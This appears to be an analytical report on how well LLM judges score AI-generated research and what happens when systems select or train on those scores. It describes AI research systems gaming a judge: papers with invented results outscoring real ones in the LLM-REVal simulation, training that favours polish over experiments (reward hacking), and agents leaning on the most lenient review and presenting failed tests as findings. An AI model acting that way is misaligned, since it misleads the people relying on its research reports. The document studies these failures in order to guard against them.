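| Part of the review | What a judge can check | What it still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs | Whether each step follows | Whether the theorem matters |
| Experiments | Whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers | Whether the experiment tests the claim |
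| Citations | Whether a source exists and supports the sentence | Whether the paper omits important work |
| Novelty | Whether a particular earlier paper had the same idea | Whether any other paper did |

A single earlier paper can disprove an idea's novelty, but no document can confirm it. A judge that searches the literature may therefore be reliable when it finds a match but much less reliable when it finds nothing.

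These checks also require the right materials, such as the paper's code, which the Automated Reviewer doesn't get.

Expert judgment is the only available reference for how important a result is or how promising an untested idea is, because no proof, test or reference answer exists for either. In the small panels, experts often disagreed with one another.

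## Research systems that select or train on a judge's score

When a system produces hundreds of ideas or drafts, experts can't review them all. The developer may therefore use a model judge's scores, either to choose which ones to keep or to train the system. Either way, the judge's errors affect which research gets done.

### The best of 100 candidates

Measure each candidate's true quality t and its judge score s in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

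t = r × s + e

where e averages zero and has no connection to the score. Picking the candidate with the highest score therefore favors neither a high e nor a low one, so

expected quality of the top-scored candidate = r × expected highest score

The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so a perfect judge (r = 1) choosing from 100 candidates would pick one that much better than average. A judge with r = 0.35, near the level Bao and colleagues found for research ideas, would pick one only 0.88 standard deviations better than average, roughly what a perfect judge would get from three candidates.

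| Number of candidates | Perfect judge | r = 0.70 | r = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.35 |

Improving a judge's correlation with human reviewers (r) helps much more than adding candidates. Selecting from 10 candidates with a judge at r = 0.70 yields about as much improvement as selecting from 1,000 with a judge at r = 0.35.

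These are averages, and individual winners vary a lot. With r = 0.35 and 100 candidates, the winner is worse than the average candidate about 18% of the time. The judge's score is little help in spotting these cases, because the winning score is always far above average.

The r in this calculation should be the judge's correlation with whatever the developer wants from the research. Bao and colleagues' 0.35 is a correlation with one scientist's noisy rating. By the earlier estimates, the correlation with the stable quality behind those ratings might be 0.45 to 0.60, which would put the winner 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations above average. But if the developer wants ideas that turn out to be right, the judge's correlation may be below 0.35, because the scientists were only predicting which ideas were true.

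A weak judge is more useful as a first filter. Suppose the judge with r = 0.35 picks the top 10 of 100 candidates, and experts then correctly pick the best of those ten. The winner would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 if the experts had seen ten random candidates.

### How selection can make the winner worse

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so a higher score always means a better candidate on average. Suppose instead that 1 candidate in 100 has a flaw that fools the judge, such as an impressive result that the system made up. These candidates are one standard deviation worse than average but always get the top score. The others follow the formula with r = 0.35.

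| Number of candidates | Chance that a flawed one wins | Expected quality of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3% | +0.26 |
| 10 | 10% | +0.39 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

With 100 candidates, the developer would do better to pick one at random. Validating the judge beforehand could easily miss the problem, because a validation set of 50 candidates would contain no flawed ones about 60% of the time. Even in a very large set, flawed candidates that scored 4 standard deviations above average would lower the correlation only from 0.35 to about 0.29.

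Training on the score is riskier than picking from a fixed pool. Selection can pick a flawed output only if the pool happens to contain one, whereas training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including flawed ones. Training can also change features that hardly varied in the outputs people used to validate the judge. If an hour of polishing raises a draft's score by two points and an hour of experiments raises it by one, training will favor polishing even if it adds nothing to the research, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

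Training on a judge's score can still work, as it did for Goel and colleagues' research plans. Their judge scored each plan against specific requirements, which may have rewarded polish without substance less than a general question about quality would.

### Papers with invented results

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a publishing system in which models both write and review papers. The study took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. The models searched the literature, chose ideas and planned experiments, but they predicted the results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long.

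DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all the papers, playing three reviewers and an area chair. Each reviewer scored a paper before and after a simulated reply from its author, and the area chair gave a final score. A paper was accepted if its seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

The judge had seemed reasonable on human-written papers. On 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, and it predicted 73.7% of decisions correctly. Half of those papers were rejected with scores of 1 to 4, and half were accepted with scores of 6 to 9. Leaving out the papers in between probably made both results better than they would be on an ordinary mix of submissions.

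| | Human papers | Model-written papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Share of same-keyword pairs won | 26% | 66% |

A difference of less than 0.3 points had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6. The judge, which saw only the text, gave higher scores to papers whose experiments were never run. A research system that used these scores to choose between running an experiment and making up its result would have had no incentive to run it.

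Li and colleagues checked this preference on the 15 pairs in which the judge had most strongly favored the model-written paper. Two people compared the papers in each pair without knowing which was which. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their verdicts and the model-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

That is 17 verdicts to 10, too few to show that people preferred the human papers. But a judge that was tracking quality should have been right most often on the pairs with the largest gaps, and people didn't agree with it even there. The test probably also disadvantaged the human papers, because the researchers removed their figures and appendices to hide who had written them. (Only 7 of the 13 annotators had reviewed papers before, and three were co-authors of the study.)

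Next, a model revised the low-scoring papers using the judge's reviews, and the judge scored them again. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones. After two rounds of revision, every model-written paper had passed.

Some of that rise would have happened without any revision, because papers picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading. Resubmission adds to the effect, since an unrevised paper with a 40% chance of passing each time has a 92% chance of passing within five attempts.

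Scores from other judges are more informative, since those judges neither chose the papers nor guided the revisions. Li and colleagues report them for the model-written papers:

| Judge | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, whose reviews guided the revision | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
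| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

On average, the gain in the other three judges' scores was about a third of the gain in DeepSeek-R1's. Even that smaller gain may partly reflect preferences that all the judges share.

Two co-authors checked whether the revisions had fixed the problems raised in the first reviews and agreed that 81 of 174 problems, or 47%, had improved. The study's own counts add up to 194 problems, which would make the share 42%. The revisions made the papers better written and better argued, but the total leaves out 56 problems that rewriting couldn't fix, such as missing baselines or requests to test more models. Problems of this kind determine whether a paper's evidence is any good.

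The average score of human-written papers also rose, from 5.69 to 5.94, when a model reworded 40% of their text but kept the content. This was about two-thirds of the gain human-written papers got from a full revision, although the two groups of papers weren't the same.

The judge preferred model-written papers even though they were shorter than the human ones, so telling it to ignore length wouldn't have removed the preference. It also tended to give lower scores to human papers whose abstracts used words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation" more often. A system that chose its topics by these scores might gradually do less research on what can go wrong.

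Kong and colleagues describe ARIS, an automated workflow that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through a loop of review and revision. ARIS ran more than 20 experiments and cut unsupported claims, so some of the improvement was probably real. A score from a person, or from a judge that hadn't guided the revisions, would help show how much.

Yamada and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer's scores to argue that newer models write better papers, and that more computing time for experiments also improves the papers. The trend across models was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but scores would also rise if newer models simply wrote in a style that the judge scores higher.

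Yamada and colleagues had people choose their workshop submissions by filtering the outputs at each stage and checking that the code implemented the idea correctly. Relying on the Automated Reviewer would have been risky because it passed 52% of the 2025 ICLR papers that the conference had rejected. If its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of five such papers 97% of the time.

### The original authors as graders

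In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. They asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results, a human reference that is hard to improve on.

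Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs for each question. It did all the engineering, including literature searches, debugging and hundreds of experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and then presented the failures as findings. A run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems.

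Automated review did not affect the final grades, but the agents used it for feedback throughout. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft using a NeurIPS form, and the agents could also use three outside tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The model's own reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems the authors did. But they were too mild, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright.

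The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the tabular data project, each of the ten rounds of review and revision ended in a weak reject. Some of the most serious criticisms appeared among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A judge can therefore identify the right problems without the system getting any better at research.

The Stanford tool was the most lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Relying on the most favorable review can overstate a paper's quality even when no reviewer is unusually lenient. If four reviewers make independent errors with the same standard deviation, the highest of their scores will be about one standard deviation too high on average.

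Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train research systems, because the reviews reliably rejected the agents' two drafts. But both drafts deserved rejection, as the researchers point out, so a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well. Two bad papers provide a little evidence about specificity and none about sensitivity, so Youden's J remains unknown.

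The human grades have limits too. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. There were only two questions, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, so the bias would have to be large for either to have deserved acceptance. The agents didn't hide or misreport experiments to get a better review, so an agent with access to a judge won't necessarily try to fool it.

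### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from the company's new R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

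The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% is a judge's pass rate, and its reliability depends on the judge's.

The February figure is evidence that the judge wasn't simply labelling too much work as AL4. If it had wrongly given that label to 5% of lower-level work, it would have reported about 5% in February even if Claude had led none of the work. If the judge's error rates are consistent with the February figure, at least 25% of the work in August was actually at AL4.

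But error rates can change with the mix of work, because AL3 work is much easier to mistake for AL4 than AL0 work is. Suppose the judge labels a fifth of all AL3 work as AL4. If AL3 made up 4% of the work in February and 80% in August, these mistakes would add less than 1 point to the February figure but 16 points to the August one, and the true share of AL4 work in August would be 10%. If AL3 had already been 40% of the work in February, mistaking AL3 for AL4 could add only about 2 points in August. Knowing February's AL3 share would therefore help outsiders interpret the 26%.

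According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Neither Business Today nor Mint reports any comparison with human ratings. Having people rate 200 randomly chosen pieces of work would be enough to test the 26% figure. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 10%.

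Those people would need to examine specific pieces of work, since general impressions are less reliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey about model use. METR considered the survey weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

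METR later measured Anthropic's progress differently, using internal data up to late October and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. This is some independent evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because it measures how fast the models improve, not who leads the work. The estimate may also depend partly on model judges. METR cautions that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

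### What each remedy measures

Developers can replace or supplement a judge's score in several ways, and each measures something different.

| Remedy | What it measures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the code | Performance on a fixed test | Code that does something other than the paper describes |
| Reproducing the results | Whether the code and data give the reported numbers | A badly chosen experiment |
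| Expert audit of a random sample | Average quality in the experts' opinion | Rare failures and biases that the experts share |
| Reward trained on expert ratings | Predicted expert opinion | Flaws that appear only after optimization |

Systems that improve themselves automatically already usually get their scores by running the code. Kirgis and colleagues list twelve AI research evaluations and experiments that they class as automatically verifiable. Eleven use a score that a program computes, such as a model's accuracy after training, and one (MLR-Bench) relies on model judges.

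Good writing doesn't raise a score computed by a program, but a system can still get an inflated score by fitting the quirks of a fixed test or by getting lucky on one of hundreds of attempts. Testing the winner again on data not used in the selection shows how much of the gain is real. One system on the list, AIDE2, uses separate benchmarks to decide which changes to keep. Kong and colleagues also warn that code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, so a person or another test has to confirm that the program matches the paper's description.

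Reproducing a paper means checking its claims against its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study and check that the results match. Success rates were around 20% in 2024, and models had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproduction is therefore becoming practical to use on every candidate.

A reproduction check would have rejected every model-written paper in Li and colleagues' simulation, because there were no experiments to rerun. But it might well have passed both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The agents wrote a script that reproduced all their results, and the authors' main complaint was that the experiments didn't answer the question. The check is best used to remove candidates before anyone judges the quality of the rest.

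Experts can measure how good the research is if they audit a sample of the outputs the judge selected. Auditing the original pool would miss the flaws that selection makes common. In the earlier example, 1% of the candidates were flawed, but 63% of the winners were, so a random sample of five winners would include at least one flawed candidate more than 99% of the time. Rarer flaws need larger audits. If 5% of selected papers have a serious flaw, experts must read 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

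The judge's scores would only slightly reduce the number of human labels this audit needs. With a correlation of 0.35, they would save up to 12% of the labels across the whole pool. Among the top tenth by score, the scores vary so little that the correlation falls to about 0.15 and the saving to about 2%.

A reward model trained on expert ratings is still a model judge, but it may be a better one. The correlation estimated earlier for Bao and colleagues' biology model was 0.56. If that correlation held among the top candidates, picking the best of 100 ideas would give a gain of 1.4 standard deviations instead of 0.88.

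Training a system on this reward would make that less likely, because the scientists rated ideas from models that hadn't been trained to score well on it. Once the system has learned to produce different ideas, the old ratings provide little evidence of how accurate the reward is on them. After each round of training, the developer would need to have experts rate a random sample of the new ideas and compare the rise in their ratings with the rise in the reward. If only the reward has risen, the developer should stop training on it.
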